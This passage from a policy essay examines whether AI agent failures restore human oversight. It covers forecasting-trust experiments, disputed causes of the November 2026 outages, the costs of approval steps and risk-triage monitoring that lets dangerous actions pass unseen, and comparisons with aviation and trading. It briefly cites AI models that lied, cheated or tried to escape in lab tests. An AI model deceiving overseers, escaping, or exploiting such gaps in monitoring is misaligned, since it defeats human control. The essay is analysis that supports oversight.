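|---|---|---|---|
| Students' test scores, in a laboratory | 288 | 32% | 73% if they could change half the forecasts freely; 76% if they could move each by up to 10 percentiles |
| Airline passengers by state, online | 1,040 | 47% | 77% if they could change half freely; 75% if they could move each by up to 5 ranks |
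| Students' test scores, online | 816 | 47% | 71%, 71% and 68% if they could move each by up to 10, 5 and 2 percentiles |

As the last row shows, nearly as many people chose the test-score model when they could adjust its forecasts by 2 percentiles as when they could adjust them by 10. The model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, so an adjustment of 2 could hardly correct it. Participants who could move a forecast by 10 percentiles moved it by only 5 on average.

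In a further experiment, 818 participants made ten forecasts using a method the researchers assigned, learned how well they had done, and then chose a method for ten more. Those who had been able to adjust the model were more satisfied, more tolerant of its errors and more likely to choose it again.

Dietvorst and colleagues see this as good news, because the model was more accurate than the people. It is less reassuring for human oversight, because after a failure, an "approve" button or a small power to edit may be enough to make people comfortable with an agent again, whether or not it would help them stop the next failure. But the participants were making forecasts for a small bonus, and a manager running a company's live systems has more to lose and might demand more control.

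### Did AI cause the November 2026 outages?

A failure is also less likely to bring human operators back if nobody can agree on what failed. On 12 November 2026 Microsoft's email and workplace software went down worldwide for nearly 24 hours. The next day the FAA grounded flights across the United States. On 16 November JPMorgan Chase's systems failed for hours, which delayed transactions at other banks too. An internal communications system at the National Security Agency broke down the same week.

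Lichtenberg (2026), in *Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages*, reported that Markwayne Mullin, the US Homeland Security secretary, blamed AI on the word of a contact in the technology industry. In the same interview, Mullin called the incidents "all individually unrelated". The main explanations point to quite different remedies:

| Explanation | Who gave it | Likely remedy |
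|---|---|---|
| Programs that write and repair their own code overwhelmed slower systems | Mullin's unnamed contact | Restrict the programs, perhaps with approval steps |
| Staff rushed out patches for security flaws that AI had found | Senator Mark Warner's office, about the NSA and the banks | Test patches better, by hand or by machine |
| An ordinary software bug | Microsoft and Chase | Fix the bug |
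| New fibre-optic cables flooded old equipment with data | US officials, about the grounded flights | Replace the old equipment |

Some of these explanations could be true together. An FBI official traced the Chase failure to a software release that morning. If that release was a security patch, "a bug" and "a rushed patch" describe the same event. *Trust, but prepare* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) attributes the wider run of glitches to a mix of old equipment, hurried patching and attacks. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the Trump administration saw "zero" indication of a link between the latest outages.

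The same claims about patches also produced different headlines. Stanciuc's *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (2026) blamed hurried repairs, while the headline of Tangermann's *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (2026) blamed AI, although the article was about too many patches at once. Late in the month, ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) quoted data science professor Vasant Dhar as saying that "no one has fully explained anything". AI probably contributed indirectly to the NSA and bank failures by finding flaws faster than staff could safely fix them, but there is little sign that it caused the other two.

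Even if everyone accepted the patching explanation, it would not be a clear reason to require more human approval. One executive told Forlini that people did approve the patches, but saw only a recommendation, not the systems each patch would affect. Another complained that testing was "stuck at human speed" while AI found flaws at machine speed, and a bank that agrees with him will automate its testing.

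In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) had predicted this sort of confusion because they expected warnings to be unclear and easy to explain away. They described the reaction to AI models that lied, cheated or tried to escape in laboratory tests as "a collective shrug". *Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists eight conditions that a useful warning must meet. It must be likely to happen, come early enough, and be vivid, sudden and unexpected. The public must also blame AI for it and turn against further development, and somebody must have a policy ready. The November outages were vivid and sudden, but they did not meet the condition that the public blame AI.

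That post concludes that quite plausibly no warning shot will produce an adequate response, where "adequate" means halting the development of more general and capable AI. Restoring an approval step requires far less of a government or a company, so a failure could bring some oversight back without coming close to causing a halt.

### What approval would cost

Even a company that blames its agent for an accident has to pay for the oversight. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions a day and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one. Checking them all would take 8.3 hours without a break, which is more than a normal working day. At $50 an hour, that is about $417 a day, or $104,000 over 250 working days. If the reviewer caught only 14% of the dangerous actions, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, those actions would have to cause roughly $750,000 in losses a year when unchecked for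 her work to cover its cost.

A company frightened by an agent failure may pay for a human reviewer for a while. After six months without another failure, the expense will look wasteful, even if the reviewer is the reason there hasn't been one.

Reviewing only the riskiest 2% of an agent's actions is far cheaper. Twenty actions at 30 seconds each take ten minutes and cost about $8. One person could do this for 50 agents in 8.3 hours, while approving all their actions would take about 52 people. The same person could instead spend the day on one agent, with 25 minutes for each of its 20 riskiest actions, long enough to find out what they would affect.

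But at this scale, software will choose the 20, so she will have the final say only over the actions it puts on her list. Suppose ten of the 1,000 actions are dangerous and the software lists eight of them. If she refuses six of those eight, four dangerous actions go ahead, including two that no person saw.

The company can check the software by also giving her 20 actions a day picked at random from the other 980, which takes another ten minutes. If two of those 980 were dangerous, one would turn up in her sample only about every 25 days, so the company could take months to notice that the software had got worse. A fixed rule, such as the refund shop's $100 limit, is easier to check, but works only where the risk depends on something easy to measure.

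### How far agents resemble aircraft and markets

The older record could mislead in either direction, because agents differ from aircraft and trading programs. One difference is who investigates failures. After a crash, independent investigators can examine the wreckage and the manufacturer's assumptions. Often the only account of an agent failure comes from a company with a stake in the findings. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI developers retrain a misbehaving model without finding out exactly what went wrong inside it.

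*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a system modelled on those in other security-critical industries. Developers would decide in advance which events count as incidents and report them promptly to a government agency, which would contain the damage and strengthen defences. However, *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites an OECD finding that definitions of an AI incident vary significantly. Better investigations would make causes harder to dispute, but they wouldn't necessarily support a larger role for people, since the 737 MAX reviewers wanted aircraft that depended less on a pilot's quick reaction.

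No regulator could ground agents as the FAA grounded the MAX. The MAX was one model of aircraft, while thousands of companies run agents built on many different AI models, some on their own computers. The closest equivalent is the European Commission's power to restrict an AI model's access to the EU market. A sudden, general return of human oversight is therefore less likely than in aviation, where even a 20-month grounding ended with the flight-control software still on board.

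Deaths attract attention, especially when they happen together. Birkland, following the political scientist John Kingdon, notes that a plane crash gets a reaction that scattered car accidents don't, although flying is safer. Most agent mistakes will probably resemble the car accidents, with small losses spread over many customers. The harm from Michigan's fraud software was similarly scattered, and humans still regained the decision there, so visible deaths can't be essential to restoring oversight.

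Agents are closer in speed to trading programs than to aircraft, which favours automatic halts over approval steps. Exchanges already had rules for imposing such halts everywhere at once. IT Brew quotes a former corporate finance professional, Peter Atanasoff, who imagines retailers' agents all rushing to order a year's stock from overseas suppliers in a marketplace with no circuit breakers. But much of what agents do, such as issuing a refund or releasing software, can usually wait an hour for a person to approve it. A share order can't, so restoring human approval is more feasible for agents than it was for the exchanges.

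An approval step is very easy to switch on, while Boeing's safety changes take years to install. After a bad failure, approval steps could therefore spread much faster than any safety measure in aviation. They could disappear just as fast, because a manager can usually switch them off without asking a regulator.

The hardest difference to judge is how general an agent's work is. The same AI model may answer emails, write software and move money, so one failure can alarm companies that had no part in it, as the Hugging Face break-in alarmed banks. This range of work also means there is no single job to return to a human operator. DeLeo and colleagues observe that political attention depends partly on whether a problem is discrete or spans several policy areas, and agents fall under banking, employment, consumer and security rules at once. After a false payment, a company may put a clerk back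 in charge of payments and, in the same month, let the same model answer all its customers' emails.
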